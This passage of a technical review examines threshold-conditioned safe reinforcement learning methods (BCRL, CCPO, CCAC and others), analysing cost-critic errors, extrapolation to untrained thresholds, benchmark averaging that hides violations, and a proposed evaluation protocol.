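In a random environment, BCRL's rule may exclude policies that satisfy the original constraint. One reason, which applies even without randomness, is that every action has to fit the budget on its own. The robot with a threshold of 2.5 for a single trip can't take the main road at a cost of 4 even half the time, so it earns 6 instead of 8.

The other reason is that BCRL gives every next state the same spare amount. In the advertising example, an ad costs 1 and each visit has a budget of 0.5. Buyers and browsers both have a minimum attainable cost of 0, so BCRL gives each of them a budget of 0.5. Neither budget covers an ad, so the advertiser earns nothing. Boutilier and Lu's assignment gives the whole budget to buyers and earns 5.

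These examples are harsh because one action uses a large share of the budget. Brahmanage and Kumar found a much smaller loss in a grid world, where the agent earns −1 per step until it reaches a goal. The agent moves in the intended direction with probability p and otherwise in one of the other three directions. For a range of p and two budgets, they compared BCRL with the exact solution of the constrained problem, which a linear-programming solver can find because the model is known.

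Both methods met the cost constraint wherever a solution existed, and BCRL's return was slightly lower than the other method's. The gap closed as p rose and the movement became less random. At low p, the movement was so random that no policy could satisfy the budget, and the solver found no solution. The published curves stop at that point, so the experiment doesn't test how BCRL behaves at a threshold that no policy can meet.

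With several costs, the restriction can be too loose as well as too strict, because BCRL computes a separate minimum for each cost and treats a state as safe if every minimum is within its own budget. Suppose one route has 5 units of collision risk and no energy cost, and the only alternative has no collision risk and 5 units of energy cost. Both minimums are 0, so a state with a budget of 2 for each cost counts as safe. But neither route, nor any mix of the two, stays within both budgets.

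### Navigating the Singapore Strait

Brahmanage and Kumar also tested BCRL on ship navigation, using about two years of tracking records from tankers and cargo vessels in the Singapore Strait. The data contain roughly 125,000 trajectories, 80% of them for training. The agent controls one ship, and the surrounding vessels replay their recorded paths. The agent earns a reward of 100 for coming within 200 meters of its goal and incurs a cost of 1 for each step within 555 meters of another vessel, which experts regard as a close-quarters situation. The tests used the most congested 20% of scenarios, with three seeds and 100 episodes per seed. The experiment added LSPC, a method that first learns a generative model of cautious behavior, to the CAPS and CCAC baselines.

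| | Steps in close quarters | Reached the goal | Average speed (m/s) | Deviation from the captain's path (m) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded captains | 30% | 100% | 4.4 | 0 |
| BCRL | 26% | 88% | 3.7 | 52 |
| CAPS | 23% | 73% | 5.7 | 87 |
| LSPC | 17% | 23% | 8.5 | 252 |
| CCAC | 11% | 0% | 21.4 | 371 |

BCRL had the highest rate of close-quarters steps among the learned policies, but it was the most useful. CCAC kept the greatest distance from other vessels because it sped away at about five times the captains' speed and never reached its destination. CAPS was a closer competitor to BCRL, with slightly fewer close-quarters steps and a lower success rate.

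BCRL improves on the captains by 4 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 3 between seeds. The other vessels don't react, so we can't tell from the simulation whether a maneuver would have forced a neighbor to turn. The reported measures don't compare cost with a threshold, so this tests learning from real records, not meeting a budget. It is still a good example of a task where a threshold of zero may be impossible, since even experienced captains spend nearly a third of their time in close quarters.

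### Errors in the cost critic

The theorem uses the exact V_c* and Q_c*, whereas the offline algorithm learns both from data. If the learned Q_c is lower than c + γE[V_c(s′)] by an amount e, the terms in the proof no longer cancel exactly, and the agent gains e of extra budget on each step. Over a long episode, this can add as much as e/(1 − γ) to the expected discounted cost, or 1 when e = 0.01 and γ = 0.99. A threshold of 20 over 1,000 steps corresponds to a discounted budget of 2, so this error could put the policy 50% over budget. A critic that is too high but consistent from step to step only makes the policy more cautious.

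To measure the effect, Brahmanage and Kumar stopped training the cost critic early on six tasks. The table gives the resulting cost, where a value above 1 is a violation.

| Task | 20% of training | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CarCircle1 | 2.79 | 1.22 | 1.72 | 0.50 |
| CarCircle2 | 2.49 | 3.36 | 1.03 | 0.53 |
| CarGoal1 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| CarGoal2 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
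| HalfCheetah | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Hopper | 1.09 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The paper's description of the effect as minor is fair for four of the tasks, but on the two Circle tasks a poor critic turned a policy that used half its budget into one that exceeded that budget by a factor of two or three.

Lowering the expectile moves the critic toward the lowest cost in the data, so more actions pass the test. Brahmanage and Kumar describe a lower expectile as more conservative, but in their ablation, raising it from 0.2 to 0.4 lowered the cost on seven of eight tasks. On Drone-Run, the cost fell from 0.54 to 0 and the reward from 0.58 to about 0. Ball-Run was the exception, and its cost rose from 0.07 to 3.79. Brahmanage and Kumar use a different expectile for each family of tasks, and a designer would have trouble choosing one without a simulator.

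At run time, the learned version recalculates b at every step from the costs that actually occurred, using the conversion formula above instead of the theorem's update. If the critic is too optimistic, the budget shrinks and the agent becomes more careful, whereas the theorem's update would not correct for the error. But recalculating b brings back the problem with random outcomes. In the two-branch example, the recalculated budget is 1 in both branches, and the expected cost can again reach 1.5. If the agent exceeds its budget, b becomes negative, a value that never appeared in training.

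## Untrained thresholds and comparison with retraining

A negative budget is an extreme example of an input that a policy was not trained on. More often, the user picks an ordinary threshold that is also new to the policy. The policy then has to interpolate between training thresholds or, if the new threshold is outside their range, extrapolate, which is usually harder.

Yao and colleagues trained CCPO on data collected at thresholds of 20, 40 and 60, and tested it at thirteen thresholds from 10 to 70. Three of these are the training thresholds, six (25, 30, 35, 45, 50 and 55) require interpolation, and four (10, 15, 65 and 70) require extrapolation. The published average for untrained thresholds combines the interpolation and extrapolation results.

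### Why extrapolation is harder

If CCPO's critics depend on d exactly quadratically, a prediction at any threshold is a fixed weighted sum of the predictions at 20, 40 and 60. The last column of the table gives the size of the random error in that sum relative to the error at a training threshold, assuming the errors in the three predictions are independent and equally large.

| Threshold | Weight on 20 | Weight on 40 | Weight on 60 | Relative error |
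| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 0.38 | 0.75 | −0.13 | 0.85 |
| 15 | 1.41 | −0.56 | 0.16 | 1.52 |
| 10 | 1.88 | −1.25 | 0.38 | 2.28 |
| 0 | 3.00 | −3.00 | 1.00 | 4.36 |
| 70 | 0.38 | −1.25 | 1.88 | 2.28 |

Between the training thresholds, the errors partly cancel. Beyond them, the weights grow and alternate in sign, so the errors grow too.

The signs of the weights matter for safety because an error that only makes the policy more cautious inside the training range can make it unsafe outside it. Suppose again that the correct cost predictions for some action are 18, 30 and 36 at the three training thresholds, which gives 9.75 at a threshold of 10. If the critic's prediction at 40 is 2 too high, its prediction at 30 is 1.5 too high, but its prediction at 10 is 2.5 too low because the weight on 40 is negative there.

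Extrapolating to stricter thresholds also differs from extrapolating to looser ones. An error of 2.5 is a quarter of a threshold of 10 but less than 4% of a threshold of 70. A policy that stops changing at the edges of its training range will meet looser thresholds but exceed stricter ones. The real critics are neural networks, so these weights are only an illustration, but the training data give a network no better information about thresholds outside the data than they give a quadratic.

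Offline methods can avoid some extrapolation by generating training budgets artificially. BCRL's training budgets go up to the largest possible discounted cost of 100, so a user's threshold can fall outside their range only by being too tight. However, at least 85% of these budgets are above 15, while the benchmark's thresholds for 1,000-step episodes become discounted budgets of only 2 to 8. Raising the budget above 15 should hardly change the policy in most tasks, because Brahmanage and Kumar found that nearly all recorded actions in those tasks already fit within a budget of 15, according to the learned cost critic.

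### What CCPO's error bound covers

Yao and colleagues prove that the error of CCPO's critics at any threshold in a chosen interval is at most

q B(p) σ K √M / N^β(p),

and that the same expression limits how far the policy's expected cost exceeds the threshold. Here N is the number of training thresholds, M is the number of features in each critic and K limits the size of each feature. The polynomial has degree p, and σ measures how much of the threshold's effect the polynomial misses. B and β depend only on p, and q depends on the desired confidence (1.96 for 95%).

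The theorem requires training thresholds that divide the interval evenly. If the interval must start and end at training thresholds, it runs from 20 to 60, and the tests at 10, 15, 65 and 70 fall outside it. If the interval can extend beyond them, the training thresholds 20, 40 and 60 divide the interval from 0 to 80 into four equal parts, and all thirteen tests fall inside it.

The generous reading loosens the bound, because one constant B(p) has to hold at the worst point of the interval. In the quadratic example, the relative error never exceeds 1 between 20 and 60 but reaches 4.36 at 0 and at 80, so the bound for the wider interval has to be more than four times as loose. Thresholds near 0 may also be infeasible, leaving no best policy for the critics to approximate. The tests at 10 and 15 are better understood as an experiment on extrapolation than as a check of the theorem.

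Several other features limit what the bound can tell a designer:

- It is in units of cost. A bound of 5 is tolerable at a threshold of 60 and amounts to half of a threshold of 10.
- σ describes the critics of the best policy at every threshold, which nobody knows before solving the problem, so a designer can't calculate the bound for a real task.
- It has no term for the policy network, which only approximates the target distributions that CCPO computes. Any error there adds to the violation.
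- A higher degree p appears to help, because β grows with it, and Yao and colleagues conclude that a more capable model needs fewer training thresholds. But three thresholds determine at most a quadratic. A model with more freedom than that can match the data at all three and still be wrong in between.

The useful prediction is that error falls as N grows. Testing it would require training CCPO at several values of N, but the main experiment on this question varied N only for a baseline.

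### Three training thresholds against six

In that experiment, Yao and colleagues compared CCPO, trained at thresholds of 20, 40 and 60, with two sets of interpolated TRPO policies. One set used the same three thresholds and the other used six, from 20 to 70 in steps of 10. The table gives the average violation over the thirteen test thresholds.

| Method | Ball-Circle | Car-Circle | Drone-Circle | Drone-Run | Average |
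| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CCPO, 3 thresholds | 0.59 | 1.60 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Interpolated TRPO, 3 thresholds | 4.50 | 7.84 | 6.55 | 47.97 | 16.72 |
| Interpolated TRPO, 6 thresholds | 2.66 | 11.90 | 5.20 | 30.20 | 12.49 |

CCPO also earned about 9% more reward on average than either set of TRPO policies. Yao and colleagues conclude that CCPO is at least twice as efficient as exhaustively training single-threshold agents.

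The averages depend heavily on Drone-Run, which accounts for 72% of the violation of the three-threshold TRPO policies. Without it, the average violation is 6.3 with three thresholds and 6.6 with six. Doubling the number of policies therefore did not improve average safety on the remaining tasks, and it made Car-Circle worse. One possible reason is the rule for thresholds below 20, which extrapolates from the two nearest policies. For a request of 10, adding a policy at 30 changes the nearest pair from 20 and 40 to 20 and 30, and the weights from 1.5 and −0.5 to 2 and −1. The new policies make interpolation easier but downward extrapolation more extreme, and none of them is below 20, where a user most needs them.

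The comparison also leaves out Ant-Run, the one task where interpolated TRPO was safer than CCPO. With Ant-Run included, the three-threshold averages would be 1.2 for CCPO and 13.4 for TRPO. CCPO would still be much safer on average, but the four tasks compared don't show that interpolation is sometimes safer.

The claim about exhaustive training needs more caution. Exhaustive training would mean training thirteen policies, one for each test threshold, with no interpolation. The experiment also measures training by the number of thresholds, not by the amount of interaction with the simulator, which is the resource a designer has to budget.

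### Conditioned policies against specialists

The published averages allow a rough comparison with specialists, meaning policies trained for one threshold. At thresholds 20, 40 and 60, the interpolation rule puts all its weight on one policy, so the interpolated baseline is the TRPO specialist for that threshold. The average for these three can be calculated from the averages over all thirteen thresholds and over the ten untrained ones. The table gives the results, with reward first and violation second.

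| Task | CCPO at 20, 40, 60 | TRPO specialists at 20, 40, 60 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ball-Circle | 750, about 0 | 700, 0.9 |
| Car-Circle | 421, 2.0 | 463, 3.5 |
| Drone-Circle | 647, about 0 | 677, 4.3 |
| Drone-Run | 469, about 0 | 454, 6.6 |
| Ant-Run | 664, 2.7 | 712, 0.9 |

The violation figures are approximate because the published averages for CCPO are slightly inconsistent and three of the results are just below zero. Neither approach is clearly better, since the specialists earned 5% to 10% more reward on three tasks and CCPO had fewer violations on four.

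The specialists also perform much better at their own thresholds than when they are mixed. On Drone-Circle, their reward was 677 at the training thresholds and 292 elsewhere. On Drone-Run, their average violation rose from 6.6 to 60. So most of CCPO's advantage over this baseline comes from thresholds where no specialist exists. Because the specialists were trained with TRPO, a different algorithm from CCPO, the comparison can't show how much performance is lost by conditioning on the threshold. Measuring that would require specialists trained with CVPO, which CCPO extends.

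In the offline setting, Brahmanage and Kumar compared BCRL with both kinds of method on all 38 DSRL tasks. Each result is an average over three seeds, the benchmark's three standard thresholds and 20 episodes. Each cell gives reward, then normalized cost.

| Method | Training | SafetyGymnasium (21 tasks) | BulletSafetyGym (8) | MetaDrive (9) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BCRL | Once | 0.38, 0.57 | 0.58, 0.67 | 0.69, 0.81 |
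| CAPS | Once | 0.36, 0.76 | 0.57, 0.86 | 0.38, 0.54 |
| CDT | Once | 0.54, 1.06 | 0.68, 1.04 | 0.42, 0.80 |
| LSPC | Once | 0.34, 1.10 | 0.60, 1.01 | 0.74, 1.24 |
| CCAC | Once | 0.41, 3.18 | 0.54, 1.07 | −0.06, 0.07 |
| Imitation of safe trajectories | Per threshold | 0.34, 0.75 | 0.52, 0.82 | 0.18, 0.58 |
| BCQ-Lagrangian | Per threshold | 0.50, 3.29 | 0.74, 3.11 | 0.54, 2.05 |
| COptiDICE | Per threshold | 0.37, 2.65 | 0.55, 2.55 | 0.58, 2.77 |
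| Constraints-penalized Q-learning | Per threshold | 0.27, 2.79 | 0.33, 1.12 | −0.06, 0.06 |

BCRL was the only method whose average cost was within the limit on all 38 tasks. CAPS exceeded the limit on 4 tasks and CDT on 17. BCRL has one version for random environments and one for deterministic environments. The table uses the first for two task families and the second for MetaDrive. Both versions stayed within the limit on every task, but the choice between them affects reward, since the version for random environments earned only 0.48 on MetaDrive.

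The four specialists in the lower half of the table are weak, so their results don't show that retraining for each threshold is worse than training once. The safest only imitates the compliant trajectories, and BCQ-Lagrangian exceeded its limits by a factor of two to three despite training for them. O3SRL, a stronger specialist, met a threshold of 5 on all eight BulletSafetyGym tasks, which none of the three conditioned methods in the same test did. That test did not include BCRL.

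Retraining is also fast for some offline methods. Brahmanage and Kumar trained BCRL in about 8.5 minutes per SafetyGymnasium task on one graphics card, and report that several baselines took two to three hours. At that speed, training thirteen separate policies would take less than two hours. Saving computation is therefore a weak reason to condition a fast offline method on the threshold. Better reasons are that the user can change the limit mid-episode and has only one network to store. The case for conditioning is stronger online, because each additional policy has to explore and may do so unsafely.

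### Why CCAC's cost differs between papers

CCAC's normalized cost on SafetyGymnasium was 3.18, while Guo and colleagues reported an average of 0.39 and no violations on nine tasks. Most of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. In Brahmanage and Kumar's runs on the same nine tasks, CCAC also stayed within the limit every time and averaged 0.68.

The high costs come from SafetyGymnasium's sixteen navigation tasks, none of which Guo and colleagues tested. CCAC exceeded the cost limit on fourteen of them. Its cost averaged 4.0 times the limit across all sixteen and was 11.3 times the limit on the worst. On the five SafetyGymnasium tasks with a speed limit, its cost averaged 0.62 times the cost limit.

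There are several possible reasons for the failures on navigation:

- The generator may have become the bottleneck that Guo and colleagues expected in tasks with more dimensions.
- Brahmanage and Kumar used the published code and settings, which nobody had tuned for these tasks. They tuned BCRL by hand and with an automated search.
- They trained CCAC for 100,000 steps on these tasks, while Guo and colleagues used 200,000 or 300,000 on eight of their nine. But 100,000 steps were enough on the original nine tasks, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.
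- If CCAC's floor on the predicted cost of over-budget pairs stayed at 5, it did little to discourage them at thresholds of 20 to 80. The speed-limit tasks used the same thresholds without trouble, however.

On MetaDrive, CCAC had one of the lowest costs, 0.07, but it didn't learn to drive usefully, because its reward on all nine tasks was below the lowest recorded return.

Different research groups can get very different results for the same method, task and threshold. On Car-Run with d = 5, Guo and colleagues measured a cost of 0.19 times the limit for CCAC, but CCAC's cost in the O3SRL experiments was about 25 times the limit, probably because training collapsed. With three seeds, one collapsed run can dominate an average, and readers can't tell from the tables how often that happened.

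The LSPC paper reports the best policy found by testing every 20,000 steps during a million steps of training. Finding the best policy this way requires a simulator, which an offline agent is not supposed to have. Brahmanage and Kumar instead stopped at the benchmark's usual number of steps and took the final policy. On SafetyGymnasium, LSPC's average cost was 1.10 by their procedure and 0.46 by the original one. The lower figure reflects both longer training and selection, so we can't tell how much each contributed, but their combined effect is larger than most of the differences between methods in the table.

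Normalized costs from papers that use different thresholds aren't comparable. If a policy ignores its threshold and always has the same cost, its normalized cost is 3.4 times higher at a threshold of 5 than on average over 10, 20 and 40. BCQ-Lagrangian averaged 16.7 on CCAC's nine tasks in Guo and colleagues' tests, which used thresholds of 5 and 10. The figures that Brahmanage and Kumar list for the same tasks at the looser benchmark thresholds average 4.6. The change of thresholds could explain nearly all of this 3.6-fold difference in the averages, although results on individual tasks vary much more.

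BCRL has a smaller inconsistency in its definition of normalized cost. The main text divides cost by the threshold, while a formula in the appendix rescales cost between the lowest and highest recorded values. The results fit the first definition, since the CDT figures come from a benchmark that uses it. Under the second, a value of 1 would mean the highest recorded cost, regardless of the threshold.

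### What the averages hide

The benchmark thresholds always have the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, so it is possible to calculate how large a violation the average can hide. For a policy with a constant cost C and a strictest threshold d, the average normalized cost is

(C/d)(1 + 1/2 + 1/4)/3 = 0.583 C/d.

This is below 1 for any C up to 1.71d, so a policy that ignores its threshold can exceed the strictest limit by 71% and still count as safe. A policy that has no cost at the two looser thresholds can exceed the strictest by almost 200% and still count as safe.

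The IQL version of CAPS, for example, met the average limit on 34 of the 38 tasks but the strictest of the three thresholds on only 28, so on at least six tasks it met the average limit and failed the strictest one.

Averaging over episodes can also hide individual episodes that exceed the threshold. Suppose a policy runs for 20 episodes at each of three thresholds. At d = 10, fourteen episodes have a cost of 4 and six have a cost of 30. At d = 20, sixteen have a cost of 5 and four have a cost of 40. At d = 40, eighteen have a cost of 8 and two have a cost of 60.

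| Threshold | Mean cost | Normalized cost | Episodes over the limit | Mean excess per episode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 11.8 | 1.18 | 30% | 6 |
| 20 | 12.0 | 0.60 | 20% | 4 |
| 40 | 13.2 | 0.33 | 10% | 2 |
| Average | 12.3 | 0.70 | 20% | 4 |

This policy would have a normalized cost of 0.70 on the benchmark and count as safe, even though nearly a third of the episodes at the strictest threshold have a cost of three times the limit. The mean cost also barely changes with the threshold, so the policy is hardly adjustable.

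The mean excess, which Yao and colleagues use, detects the violations, but it counts an excess of 4 the same at every threshold, although 4 is 40% of a threshold of 10 and 10% of a threshold of 40. CCPO's average of 3.13 on Ant-Run could come from an excess of about 3 at every threshold, or from an excess of about 20 at thresholds of 10 and 15 and none at the others. The second case would be much worse for a user who needs a strict limit.

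The published standard deviations show that high-cost episodes or runs are common. On PointButton1, BCRL's normalized cost averaged 0.79 with a standard deviation of 2.10. Since costs are never negative, at least one of the averaged results must have been more than six times its threshold. On seven other tasks, BCRL's average was between 0.90 and 0.99, so some of these averages could exceed the limit of 1 on a new set of episodes.

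### A more informative test

A better test would first find the range of thresholds worth testing. The cost incurred by a policy trained only to minimize cost estimates the lower end. The cost incurred by a policy trained without any constraint gives the upper end, because raising the threshold above that has no effect. Within this range, the test thresholds should be closer together at the low end, where violations are more likely and larger relative to the limit. The test should report results separately for the training thresholds, the thresholds between them, and the thresholds beyond them on each side.

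The main result should be a plot of realized cost and reward against requested cost, like the one Guo and colleagues made for CCAC. A useful control is to run the same policy with its threshold input fixed at one value. If cost and reward don't change, the policy isn't using the input.

For each threshold, test results should also include the share of episodes over the limit and a high percentile of cost, even when the formal constraint covers only average cost. Estimating these takes more than the usual 60 episodes (20 for each of three seeds). If none of 60 independent episodes exceeds the limit, the true violation rate could still be about 5%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 episodes without a violation.

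The reference at each threshold should be a specialist that uses the same base algorithm, the same data and the same amount of tuning. For BCRL, this means training on a single threshold. If the conditioned policy's reward and cost are close to the specialist's, conditioning has not hurt performance at that threshold. Comparing a new conditioned method with older specialists, as in the table of 38 tasks, mixes the effect of conditioning with improvements in the base algorithm.

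Comparing a conditioned policy with retrained specialists takes a moderate amount of compute if the offline method is fast. Based on Brahmanage and Kumar's timings for SafetyGymnasium, training thirteen BCRL specialists would take about 110 minutes. Running 100 test episodes at each threshold would take about 90 minutes for the specialists and another 90 for the conditioned policy. With three seeds, the total is about 15 hours per task on one graphics card, most of it spent on testing.
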